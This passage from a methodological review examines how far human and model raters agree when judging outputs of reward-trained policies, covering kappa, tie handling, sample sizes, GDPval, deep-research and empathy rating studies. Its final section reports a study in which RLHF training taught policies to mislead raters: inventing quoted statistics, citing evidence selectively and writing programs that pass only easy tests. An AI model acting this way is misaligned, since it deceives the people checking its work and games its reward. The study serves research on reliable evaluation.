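After the human study, three models compared the same pairs of plans under the experts' guidelines. The models' majority verdict matched the experts' majority on 69.2% of goals, with a kappa of 0.297.

The 69.2% agreement is unimpressive by itself. The experts preferred the trained policy's plan about 70% of the time, so a judge that always picked that plan, without reading either, would have matched them about as often. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which was 56% here. The jury's kappa of 0.30 means it achieved 30% of the possible improvement over chance. The uncertainty is large (±0.198), so the true kappa could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.50. The jury therefore had some ability to identify the goals on which the experts preferred the untrained model's plan, but it disagreed with them on three goals in ten. Part of that disagreement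 comes from the experts themselves, since no judge can reliably match a majority that might have gone the other way with three different experts.

The jury's average also conceals large differences between its members.

| Judge | Matches experts' majority | Kappa | Trained policy's win rate on machine-learning goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 75.3% | 0.44 | 62.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 73.9% | 0.27 | 80.0% |
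| Claude-4-Sonnet | 50.0% | 0.08 | 51.8% |

The experts' figure was 70.0%. A developer who consulted only Claude would have concluded that training had barely helped, and one who consulted only Gemini would have overestimated the gain. Goel and colleagues also trained policies on medical papers and on preprints from other sciences, but no expert judged those plans. Claude preferred the trained policy in only 28.5% and 29.3% of these comparisons, while the other two models preferred it in 56% to 69%. The evidence of improvement outside machine learning comes from these judgments and from rubric scores by the same three models.

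Experts and models also marked the rubric very differently. Experts were told to fail a criterion for any relevant weakness, but they were lenient and passed 79.8% of criteria for the trained policy and 73.8% for the untrained model. On the larger set of test goals, the three models passed between 23% and 41% for the trained policy and between 18% and 36% for the untrained one. Both groups scored the trained policy higher, but an absolute score such as "80% of criteria satisfied" mostly depends on who did the marking.

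### No rival reward, and no plan carried out

The experts compared a trained policy with an untrained one. Their verdict supports the claim that training on this reward helped, but another reward might have helped just as much.

Goel and colleagues did compare rewards with each other, using a smaller policy and models as judges. A policy trained on the full reward won 63.4% of comparisons against one whose reward used only the general guidelines, and 69.1% against one whose reward used only the goal-specific criteria. But on feasibility, the judges chose the full-reward policy in only 16.2% and 28.6% of comparisons, respectively. The full reward thus seems to trade simplicity for thoroughness, as it did in the experts' comparison, but by a wider margin. People might have judged that tradeoff differently from the models, and this was the comparison where their opinion would have helped to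 choose a reward.

Nobody carried out any of the plans either, so the 73.4% for likely outcomes is a forecast by readers, with no gold label to check it against. Goel and colleagues defend expert preference as a useful proxy when the system's job is to assist scientists, and it is hard to see what else they could have used at this scale. But the grader and the experts may both favor plans that look thorough, including ones with extra controls and evaluations that may add nothing to the finished study. The experts judged 84% of the rubric's criteria to be at least necessary for a good plan, which supports the choice of criteria, but a plan can meet every necessary criterion and still fail when someone tries it.

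### Smaller panels in other reward studies

Most recent papers on rewards that include human raters use far fewer of them. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained the small model Qwen3-4B to write short fiction. They suspected that a policy trained against a fixed rubric soon learns to exploit it, so they introduced the criteria gradually. A frozen copy of the model compared eight stories in pairs on each criterion in use, and each story's reward was the share of the other seven that it beat. Every 100 steps, they added a new criterion and gave it half of the total weight, with the earlier criteria sharing the rest. They chose this interval after training policies on one criterion alone for 200 steps. The policies kept improving on that criterion, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then fell.

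Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, one from the trained policy and one from the model it started from. They preferred the trained policy's story 70.5% of the time and were unanimous on 70.8% of pairs. The calculation used for the research plans gives a kappa of about 0.53 here. The paper's main claim is that gradual criteria work better than a fixed rubric, but no annotator compared stories from those two methods. GPT-5.2 judged that comparison and preferred the gradual method's stories 71.4% of the time.

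The three non-expert volunteers in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* also compared a trained policy with its own starting point. The study did compare policies that differed only in their reward, but it used automatic benchmarks to judge them. Averaged over three benchmarks, a learned reward model scored 44.2, a rubric reward 47.2, and the full reward, which added an overall quality score and programmed checks to the rubric, 49.9. The rubric reward's lead over the learned reward model came from tests of following exact instructions. On the writing benchmark, the learned reward model was slightly ahead, at 58.7 against 57.9. The volunteers never compared those two policies side by side, though ordinary readers could have helped to decide which wrote better.

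| | Research plans | Stories | General prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 25 experts, three per goal | Three professional annotators | Three non-expert volunteers |
| Pairs of outputs | 100 | 500 | 150 |
| Main question | Usefulness to a graduate student | Better story overall | Which response better satisfies the prompt |
| Precautions | Plans labelled A and B; rubric shown last | Random order | Anonymous, random order |
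| Agreement reported | Unanimous on 33 goals | Unanimous on 70.8% of pairs | Separate totals for each rater |
| Estimated kappa | About 0 | About 0.5 | Not calculable from totals |
| Trained policy preferred | 70.0% | 70.5% | 50.7%, with 40.7% ties |

The raters with the most expertise and time agreed least, though their expertise is unlikely to be the cause. Two research plans can each be better in several respects, and experts may reasonably weigh those respects differently. By contrast, the difference in quality between stories a small model wrote before and after training may be obvious to most readers. The matching figures of about 70% don't show that the two rewards are equally good, because the starting models, tasks and raters differ.

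Reviewers in the three studies also answered different questions. The volunteers gave one overall verdict on factual accuracy, completeness, coherence and writing quality, so their preference doesn't show whether accuracy improved. The experts and the story annotators answered several questions separately, which revealed the weakness in feasibility.

### Ties and confidence intervals

The trained policy's win rate with the volunteers, which is 51%, 71% or 85% depending on how ties are counted, also needs a margin of error. By majority verdict, the volunteers preferred the trained policy on 76 pairs and the original on 13, and called 61 ties. For a share p of n independent comparisons, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

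p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With ties in the total, p is 76/150 and the interval runs from 43% to 59%. Because 61 of the 150 pairs are ties, two equally good policies would each win about 30% of the total. The whole interval lies well above 30%, so it points to a preference among the volunteers even though it includes 50%.

With ties dropped, p is 76/89 and n is 89, and the interval runs from 78% to 93%. This answers the question of direction clearly, although it hides the fact that the volunteers saw no clear difference on two pairs in five. If each tie counts as half a win, the interval runs from 66% to 76%. (The formula needs a small change in this case, since a comparison now has three possible values.)

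| Treatment of ties | Trained policy's share | 95% interval | Share if the policies were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the total, counted for neither | 51% | 43–59% | 30% |
| Half a win each | 71% | 66–76% | 50% |
| Dropped | 85% | 78–93% | 50% |

Judging by their separate totals, the three raters seem to have differed mainly in how readily they called a tie. One called ties on 34% of pairs and another on 47%, and their win rates ranged from 45% to 55% with ties included in the total. With ties excluded, all three win rates fall between 83% and 85%. If a study reports only a win rate that includes ties in the total, that figure partly reflects how cautious its raters were.

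For the question the volunteers answered, 150 pairs were enough. They would not have been enough for a close contest between two rewards.

### How many comparisons a close contest needs

Suppose raters truly prefer one policy 55% of the time, and a developer wants to tell this apart from an even split. The usual standards are a 5% risk of announcing a preference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. For a true preference p, the number of independent comparisons needed is roughly

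n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)².

For p = 0.55, the bracket comes to 0.98 + 0.42 = 1.40. Its square is about 1.95, and dividing by 0.05² gives about 780 comparisons. Because the gap is squared in the denominator, halving it requires about four times as many comparisons.

| True preference | Comparisons without ties | Total if ties are as common as in the 150-pair study |
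|---|---|---|
| 55% | 780 | 1,320 |
| 60% | 190 | 330 |
| 70% | 47 | 80 |

Making 780 comparisons of research plans at 45 minutes each would take 585 hours, more than two and a half times the hours Goel and colleagues paid for. Their 300 judgements would detect a true 55% preference only about 40% of the time, even if all were independent. The 89 untied pairs in the volunteers' study would detect it about 15% of the time. A null result from either design would be weak evidence that two rewards are equally good.

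Judgements are not independent when several raters judge the same pair. Three raters who always agreed would provide no more information than one. A standard correction divides the number of judgements by 1 + (m − 1)κ, where m is the number of raters per pair and κ is their kappa. The story annotators made 1,500 judgements, but with a kappa of 0.53 these are equivalent to about 730 independent ones, and the interval around their 70.5% is 3.3 points either way rather than 2.3. The experts on research plans agreed so little that the correction barely reduces their 300 judgements, so the published margin of 5.3 points is reasonable. Even if every trio had agreed perfectly, leaving only 100 independent judgements, the margin would be 9 points and the preference for the trained policy would still be clear.

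By this count, the story panel was almost large enough to detect a 55% preference between two rewards. Motwani and colleagues used it to confirm a preference of about 70% over the untrained model. Around 50 independent comparisons would normally be enough for that.

A developer also can't save money by comparing each trained policy with the untrained model and then comparing the win rates. Suppose one policy beats the untrained model 70% of the time and another beats it 65% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning win rates into strengths, the first policy should beat the second about 56% of the time. Detecting that preference by comparing the two policies directly takes about 600 comparisons. Detecting the gap between 70% and 65% takes nearly 1,400 comparisons for each policy, or about 2,750 in all.

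## How far expert raters agree: GDPval and deep-research reports

The experts who compared research plans agreed little, even with 45 minutes for each judgement. Larger studies give a better idea of how much agreement to expect from expert raters and how much weight to give it.

### Professionals judging work from their own occupation

OpenAI built GDPval to test whether models can do professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and mechanical engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable a professional produced in response, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck.

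For 220 of these tasks, other professionals from the same occupation read the request and the files, ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables, and explained their choices in writing. Each comparison took over an hour on average. OpenAI also timed graders the first time they saw a task, and they averaged 109 minutes. Every model produced three deliverables per task and three graders judged each one, making 1,980 comparisons per model, or about 2,000 hours of professional time at an hour each.

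The blinding was imperfect. OpenAI removed model names from the filenames but did not change the files' contents, which could reveal the model. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok.

GDPval's agreement figures are relevant here because few developers could find better-qualified raters or give them more time, although it compares models with people and so can't be used to choose between two rewards. Two human graders who judged the same deliverable agreed 70.8% of the time. An automated grader built on GPT-5 agreed with the human graders 65.7% of the time, and did worse on the output of OpenAI's own stronger models.

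### What the 71% counts

The 71% isn't the share of cases in which two graders gave the same verdict. Patwardhan and colleagues score a verdict H as 1 if the grader prefers the model's deliverable, 0 if the grader prefers the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is the average of

1 − |H₁ − H₂|,

so a tie and a win count as half an agreement. Two graders who chose between win, tie and loss at random would give the same verdict a third of the time, but would score 56% on this measure.

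Agreement also rises when one side wins most of the comparisons. GPT-4o beat the professional in only 12.5% of them. Leaving ties aside, two graders who chose at random, picking the professional 87.5% of the time, would agree on 78% of comparisons. For GPT-5, which won 39%, they would agree on 52%. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement on the weakest models, which they attribute to graders more easily telling those models' work from a professional's. That is probably true, but some of the extra agreement would appear even if the graders judged no better. A kappa for each model would separate the two effects by correcting for chance agreement. The paper reports none because, it says, the usual statistics apply less directly to ordered verdicts, though weighted forms of kappa exist for such verdicts.

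In another part of the study, a second group of professionals reviewed tasks on which GPT-5 had lost. In 23% of their ratings, they disagreed with the first grader and preferred GPT-5's deliverable. They considered only about 3% of the failures catastrophic, and their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". Many of the original verdicts were therefore based on fairly small differences.

The models have improved since then. The best model in the original *GDPval* paper won or tied 47.6% of comparisons, while the best model in its ICLR 2026 poster won or tied roughly 74%.

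### Experts on 5,651 pairs of reports

A deep-research system searches many sources and writes a long report with citations. No simple test can grade such a report, so developers often train these systems on rubric rewards. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, collected expert preferences to train a model that writes a rubric suited to each question.

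Sixteen experts, all with at least a master's degree, compared 5,651 pairs of reports. Three of them judged each pair and chose the report they preferred overall, considering its usefulness, coherence, completeness and fit to the question. Both reports came from language models, which makes this closer than GDPval to a comparison of two reward signals. To make the choice difficult, the researchers discarded reports with evident factual errors or disorganised citations and kept the two best for each question, so preferences in this dataset rarely depend on an obvious mistake.

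Two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs, and all three agreed on 57.8%. Fleiss' kappa, a form of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.428. The 71.4% is almost the same as GDPval's figure, but the two measure different things because these experts chose one report or the other, with no half credit for ties.

| Topic | Fleiss' kappa | Approximate raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | 0.503 | 75% |
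| Science and technology | 0.476 | 74% |
| Daily life | 0.371 | 69% |
| Arts | 0.348 | 67% |

The last column assumes chance agreement is 50%. Lv and colleagues attribute the differences to how far readers can verify a report's claims. This is plausible, although law and the arts differ by only eight percentage points.

Agreement among raters depends much more on the kind of question than on the topic. *MKA* (2026), a test of models on professional tasks, asked raters whether an output met specific criteria, such as a computed value falling within a set tolerance. Their agreement was 99.8% on GDPval's measure. In *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products* (2026), ten experts rated steps in the synthesis of chemicals for feasibility, strategic value, elegance and overall quality. Their agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) between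 0.13 and 0.24. The pooled result didn't depend much on any single expert, but on each of the four qualities, at least one expert's ratings pointed in the opposite direction. A developer who hired only one of the experts might therefore have reached the opposite conclusion.

Lv and colleagues also trained the same deep-research system with several kinds of rubric as the reward and had language models score its reports on a public benchmark. The system scored 42.9 with a general rubric written by people, 43.4 with rubrics written by GPT-5, and 49.3 with rubrics from the model trained on expert preferences. Scoring with the general rubric had matched the experts' preferences only 49% of the time, no better than chance. The experts' choices thus seem to have produced a better reward, but the evidence comes from model judges.

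### Why agreement falls when the contest is close

Two policies that differ only in their reward often write similar things. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) shows how this might affect raters. It tests whether expert preferences are a sound way to check an automated benchmark for deep-research systems. Five experts, four of them with PhDs, read reports on 200 computer-science questions. For each question, an expert spent 45 to 50 minutes reading reports from three of six systems and awarding gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each ranking gives three pairwise verdicts, so the study covered 600 pairs, each judged by two experts.

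The experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs. This is lower than in the other studies partly because Hwang and colleagues count a tie against a win as a full disagreement. Even if all of the remaining 45% were such cases, half credit would raise the figure only to 77.5%, so the 82.9% they report for half credit can't be right. Full credit could produce 82.9%. If they used it, the experts picked opposite winners on about 17% of pairs, and GDPval's half-credit rule would give 69%, close to GDPval's own result.

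Agreement also depended on which systems the experts were comparing.

| Systems compared | Two experts agree | Automated benchmark agrees with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best and worst | 73.1% | 83.7% |
| Best, middling and worst | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| Three best | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| Two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |

The two best systems appear to be versions of the same one, so they are a reasonable stand-in for two reward variants. If the researchers sampled the six systems evenly, each figure comparing two systems rests on only about 40 pairs, and chance could account for much of the 18-point gap between the experts' figures. But GDPval found the same pattern, and so did Stiennon and colleagues with summaries. The automated benchmark's 40-point drop is too large to attribute to chance, so developers take a risk when they trust a model to judge close contests because it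 did well on easy ones.

A simple calculation shows why closeness has this effect. Suppose that one output in each pair is better, and that each rater independently picks it with probability p. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

If raters are right 90% of the time, they agree on 82% of pairs. At 70% they agree on 58%, and at 60% on only 52%, with a kappa of 0.04. Agreement falls almost to chance while raters still have some ability to tell the outputs apart. Over enough comparisons that ability would show in the win rate, so a developer who threw out the results because of the low kappa would lose useful evidence.

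### From agreement to accuracy

The same formula can be turned round to estimate how often raters are right. If a is the share of pairs on which two raters agree, then

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

If raters agree 71% of the time (a = 0.71), each picks the better output with probability p = 0.82. On this calculation, the majority vote of three such raters is right with probability p²(3 − 2p), or about 92%, so 71% agreement is encouraging.

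The square root also has a negative solution, which gives p = 0.18. Raters who are wrong 82% of the time agree with each other exactly as often as raters who are right 82% of the time, so choosing the higher value assumes that the raters are better than chance.

The calculation also assumes that every pair is equally difficult. Suppose instead that 42% of pairs have an obvious winner, which every rater picks, and that on the other 58% raters cannot tell which output is better and guess at random. Agreement is again 71% (0.42 + 0.58 × 0.5). But each rater is now right only 71% of the time, and so is the majority of three, because the majority of three random guesses is no more accurate than one guess.

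Lv and colleagues call their experts' 71.4% agreement a practical upper bound for any model trained on those preferences. Their best rubric writer reached 65.7%, which they describe as closing most of the gap. They are right if the experts' choices on the remaining pairs are random. But if the experts make independent errors on pairs of equal difficulty, a perfect judge would match the majority's choice about 92% of the time, and their model is still far from the limit.

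*JudgmentBench* (2026) offers some evidence on which account is closer to the truth. The researchers constructed some outputs to be better than others, so the order of quality was known. Each combination of task and quality levels had between 11 and 23 judgements. Two judgements favoured the same side 55.3% of the time, but a single judgement matched the consensus of the others 66.2% of the time. If the raters had been guessing at random on every combination without an obvious winner, the second figure would also have been about 55%. Independent errors would produce a figure close to the observed 66%, which suggests that the consensus in this study contained information that individual judgements lacked. However, the raters saw different outputs built to the same specification, so the result doesn't show how well people agree about a single pair.

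The calculation is furthest off when raters share a weakness. Suppose training on one of two rewards produces outputs with a persuasive feature, such as a confident tone, and the worse output has this feature in 30% of pairs. On those pairs, each rater picks the worse output 95% of the time. On the rest, raters are right 82% of the time, as before.

| Invented case | Two raters agree | One rater is right | Majority of three is right |
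|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, equal difficulty | 71% | 82% | 92% |
| Obvious pairs and coin tosses | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Persuasive feature in 30% of pairs | 77% | 59% | 64% |

Agreement has risen while accuracy has fallen, so a developer who used agreement to check rating quality would wrongly think the ratings had improved. Adding raters helps only on the pairs without the persuasive feature, so even a very large panel would be right no more than 70% of the time. Only gold labels, or raters whom the feature doesn't sway, would reveal the problem.

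Appearance is one feature that might influence GDPval's raters in this way. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best overall results and did particularly well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did particularly well on following instructions and calculating correctly. When OpenAI told GPT-5 to check its files carefully, above all their formatting, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The graders may have been right to care about formatting, since a report full of stray black squares is worse than a clean one. But a gain of this size could decide which of two rewards is preferred, and readers can't tell from the win rate alone whether it came from better work or better presentation.

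### Crowd workers who lean the same way

Crowd workers are cheaper than experts, but in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) found that some of the workers' errors did not cancel out, which makes them matter more. They studied 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. Three experts and a varying number of crowd workers rated each conversation on scales, such as how far the supporter validated the other person's feelings. The raters judged conversations one at a time, so the study is only indirect evidence about side-by-side choices.

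Across 21 such questions, the median weighted kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts. (A weighted kappa treats a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a wide one.) The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd-expert figure, but the results for the individual questions support 0.33. Crowd ratings were higher than expert ratings on 18 of the 21 questions.

Mistaking a bad reply for a good one does more harm in a side-by-side review than rating generously, since a rater who is generous to both outputs can still pick the better one. In one conversation, a supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. One of four crowd workers agreed, but the others marked the reply as validating emotions, encouraging the person to say more, or showing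 understanding. In 48% of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. A reward that taught a policy to write friendly but dismissive replies might therefore do better with a crowd than with experts.

On one of the datasets, crowd workers agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other, even after an hour of training. Averaging several crowd ratings didn't raise agreement to the experts' level either, which would be expected if the workers tend to err in the same direction.

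The experts may not have been the right standard, however. For nine of the questions, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who had asked for support. On six of the nine, the crowd's ratings were closer to the support seekers' ratings than the experts' were, with a median weighted kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowd and the support seekers both inflated their ratings out of politeness, which would make their ratings similar even if neither group was right. That may be so, but if a supportive reply is meant to make someone feel understood, that person's own view should carry some weight. The experts were applying theories of good communication, so a developer has to decide whether the policy should follow those theories or satisfy the user.

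### Mistakes or different values

The calculations above assume that one output in each pair is really better. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* that many tasks may have no single standard, and that disagreement between experts can reflect genuine differences in professional judgement. They tried to make a language model reproduce the scores that each of nine experts gave to business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. Some experts' scores were much harder to reproduce than others'. Giving the model an expert's stated criteria, in addition to their professional background, made its predictions less accurate for seven of the nine.

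Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that experts rely on knowledge they can't easily put into words. Careless scoring could produce the same result. The experts also wrote down their criteria only after scoring, so the criteria may not describe how they scored. Lin and colleagues add that experts change their judgements over time. If so, differences in values can't fully explain why two experts' scores differ.

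Hwang and colleagues have more direct evidence that experts value different things. Their experts ranked reports overall and, for some reports, also rated individual qualities. One expert's rankings mostly followed a report's relevance and coverage, while another gave much more weight to whether the citations supported the claims. A policy that improved its citations would therefore gain more with the second expert than with the first, without either expert making a mistake.

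In a small follow-up, the experts reviewed 151 cases where they had disagreed with the automated judge about whether a passage was relevant. They could keep their own answer, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective. They firmly kept their answer in only 15–17% of cases. Experts who had written the question themselves tended to call the rest subjective, while those working on less familiar questions more often switched. So some of the original disagreement was probably error, especially where the experts knew less about the subject, and some was probably a difference in taste.

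The distinction affects how a developer should read a win rate. If raters disagree because they make mistakes, a majority vote on each pair brings the result closer to the truth. If they disagree because they want different things, the vote makes the larger group look bigger than it is. Suppose 70% of people prefer thorough answers and 30% prefer short ones, and a developer compares a policy trained on a reward for thoroughness with one trained on a reward for brevity. Individual raters will choose the thorough policy 70% of the time. The majority of three randomly chosen raters will choose it 78% of the time, and the majority of a large panel will choose it nearly always, although 30% of users would still prefer the other policy.

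A developer can partly separate noise from stable differences between raters by showing them some of the same pairs again a few weeks later, with the order reversed. If raters agree with each other on 71% of pairs and repeat their own earlier choices about as often, most of the disagreement is noise, and more comparisons will average it out. If they repeat their own choices 95% of the time, most of the disagreement comes from stable differences between raters, which could be in values or knowledge.

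## An experiment in which approval rose and correctness did not

Raters who share a weakness can agree with one another and still pick the worse output, and researchers need gold labels to notice. Wen and colleagues trained policies on rewards that imitate human judgement, asked people whether the outputs were correct, and checked those verdicts against gold labels. After training, people accepted more of the outputs, but the share that was correct hardly rose.

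Wen and colleagues call this effect "U-Sophistry". The U stands for "unintended", because the developers did nothing to encourage misleading outputs, and implies nothing about the model's intentions. Most earlier research on misleading models produced the behaviour on purpose ("I-Sophistry"), for example by prompting a model to deceive people or by training it to write flawed code whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. That research shows that a model can mislead people, but not that ordinary training would make it do so.

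The raters judged outputs one at a time, so the results bear only indirectly on side-by-side review.

### Two tasks with known answers

The first task used QuALITY, a set of reading questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (3,700 words). Three to five people, working without a time limit, had determined the right answer to each question. Wen and colleagues kept two of the four options, the right one and the wrong one with the most votes. The policy had to choose an option and write an argument for it. Only the choice counted towards correctness, so random guessing would be right half the time.

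The second task used APPS, a collection of programming problems. The policy wrote a Python program for each problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, which averaged 34.

Both starting policies were small models with about seven billion parameters. For the reading task, Llama-2-7B learned to imitate 531 answers with arguments from an earlier study of debate. For the programming task, Deepseek-Coder-7B learned to imitate the reference solutions to 2,148 problems. Both models were then trained with reinforcement learning, and the raters judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning.

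### Three rewards that imitate people

| Setup | Reward | Human judgement behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | Score from a reward model | 38,716 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers |
| Reading, task-specific reward | Score from a reward model | 8,525 examples based on people's verdicts on answers and arguments for questions of this kind |
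| Programming | 1 if the program passes the two simplest tests, otherwise 0 | A pilot study of how the raters checked programs |

The task-specific reward came from people who worked without a time limit on arguments written by humans or by GPT-4. The general reward came from people judging requests of every kind, and probably few of them had reading questions in mind.

No equally large set of human verdicts existed for programs, so Wen and colleagues designed a substitute. In the pilot, raters usually checked a program by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average, and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. To imitate this, the researchers based the reward on only the two easiest tests for each problem, defined as the two that the starting policy's programs passed most often.

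The substitute, based on the two easiest tests, predicted a rater's verdict on a program better than the program's actual correctness did. Its correlation with a rater's verdict was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two raters (0.63), while actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49.

The researchers modelled this reward on the raters' own methods, so it is less surprising that it produced programs that fooled those raters. The general reward is the harder test of whether tricks that work on a reward also work on people, because different people supplied its votes for a different purpose.

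### Raters, time limits and pay

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers on Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. After each had practised on ten arguments, they dropped those with very low accuracy, particularly anyone who agreed with whatever the model argued, and kept 35. For the programming task, they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering with experience in Python. They dropped the careless ones and those who submitted verdicts that read like ChatGPT's, and kept ten. They also disabled copying in the programming interface so raters could not paste the code into a chatbot.

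Raters on the reading task saw the passage, the question and the policy's argument, and had three minutes to decide which of the two options was right. The passage alone takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so they could search it but not read all of it. Raters on the programming task had ten minutes and could write their own tests and run the program. No rater saw the same question twice or knew which policy had produced an output.

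Raters gave their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Only ratings above 50% counted as approval, so an unsure rater who chose 50% counted as rejecting the output.

Raters earned $3 for a reading verdict if it was right and $1.50 otherwise. The pay scheme for programs was more complicated. The last column below shows what a rater who is 60% sure of a verdict could expect to earn at each level of stated confidence.

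| Confidence in the verdict | Pay if right | Pay if wrong | Expected pay at 60% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 | $5.80 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 | $3.20 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 | $2.00 |

Even a rater who guesses at random earns the most by claiming certainty, $5 on average. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they acknowledge that the stated confidence is not a true probability. The payment scheme may have raised approval in general, but it applied equally to both policies, so it doesn't explain a difference between them.

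Paying these raters for accuracy also gave them a stronger reason to be careful than most reviewers have. In an ordinary review of two reward signals, reviewers can't earn a bonus for accuracy because nobody knows the right answers.

### Approval, errors and false positives

| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
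| Correctness | About 52% before, 50% after | Barely changed | Barely changed from about 35% |
| Raters' error rate | 40.8% to 48.2% | 42.9% to 58.5% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 46.7% to 70.2% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The approximate correctness percentages come from *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, in which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later disputed whether the training setup was realistic.

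The error rates are easier to judge when compared with those of a rater who makes no effort. A rater who tossed a coin for each reading question would be wrong half the time. The actual raters did a little better than that before the model was trained, and after it was trained on the task-specific reward they did worse. A rater who rejected every program without looking at it would be wrong only about the correct ones, roughly 35% of the total. The programming raters' error rate was slightly lower than that before training, at 31.3%, and well above it afterwards.

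Training changes which questions a policy gets wrong, and this can skew a comparison of false positive rates. If the trained policy's mistakes were on harder questions, raters would miss more of them even if its outputs were no more persuasive. Wen and colleagues therefore computed the rate only on questions that both policies got wrong. Each reading question had two options, so both policies had defended the same wrong answer and only their arguments differed.

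The comparison is fair but narrow. The researchers first drew 200 questions on which the two policies were both right or both wrong, in roughly equal numbers, so each false positive rate is based on about 100 questions. They then drew 50 more on which only one policy was right, and weighted the two groups to estimate approval, correctness and error rates for the whole dataset. The same starting policy has a false positive rate of 46.7% in one reading setup and 41.0% in the other, probably because the two setups used different questions.

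The whole study took 150 hours. The main comparisons would take about 126 hours at one judgement per output, so most outputs probably had a single rater. With one rater per output, the margin of error is about 13 points for changes in the false positive rate and about 9 points for changes in approval. The false positive rate rose by 18 to 24 points, clearly more than chance would explain. The 14.3-point rise in approval for programs is also clear, but the 9.4-point rise is borderline and the 6.0-point rise could be chance. The evidence that wrong outputs became more convincing is therefore stronger than the evidence that overall approval rose.

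### Which verdicts changed

Approval and errors together show where the raters changed their minds. Suppose correctness stays constant. Let w be the change in the share of all outputs that are wrong but accepted, and r the change in the share that are correct but rejected. Approval rises with w and falls with r, while errors rise with both:

change in approval = w − r

change in error rate = w + r.

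Adding the two lines gives 2w, and subtracting the first from the second gives 2r.

| Change, in points of all outputs | Wrong but accepted (w) | Correct but rejected (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +8.4 | −1.0 |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +10.8 | +4.8 |
| Programming | +14.4 | about 0 |

With the general reward, raters accepted slightly more correct answers after training, but about nine-tenths of the rise in approval came from wrong answers. With programs, the entire rise came from wrong answers. A two-point change in correctness would shift these figures by only one point, so the conclusion holds even if correctness changed slightly.

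With the task-specific reward, raters accepted more wrong answers and also rejected more correct ones. The two changes partly cancelled out, so approval rose least in this setup even though the raters' judgement worsened most. Raters may have rejected some correct answers because they caught the policy inventing evidence for them. A developer who tracked only approval would have thought this the mildest of the three cases.

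### Better arguments for wrong answers

Wen and colleagues used the raters' written reasons to work out what had persuaded them. Both reading policies invented evidence, but the trained policy did it better. The starting policy's quotations were often irrelevant or made no sense. On a question about open-access journals, the starting policy defended the wrong answer with general remarks about publishers' costs. The trained policy chose the same answer and supported it with invented statistics, presented as quotations that named researchers, years and sums in billions of dollars. The rater agreed, citing the "statement and statistics in the article".

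Other evidence was genuine but selective. In one story, the question is whether a people called the Belphins are robots or an alien race. Both policies wrongly chose the alien race. A rater saw that the starting policy's quotation did not bear on the question. The trained policy picked out passages that made the Belphins sound foreign to Earth, and the rater thought it had supplied the evidence needed. Raters could check these passages against the story, but in three minutes they were unlikely to find the parts suggesting that the Belphins were robots.

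The trained policy also contradicted itself less. The starting policy sometimes began by defending one option and finished by defending the other, so raters could tell that something was wrong. After training, arguments for wrong answers were more coherent, and their logical errors were harder to spot.

A developer would normally want most of these changes, since an argument that quotes its source and sticks to one conclusion is more useful if the conclusion is right. But raters had been relying on bad arguments to identify bad answers, and training removed that clue by improving the arguments without improving the answers.

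### Programs that passed the raters' tests

Something similar happened with programs. The starting policy's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote, but some of the trained policy's wrong programs passed all three to five tests. The reward had trained the policy to pass easy tests, which were the kind the raters wrote.

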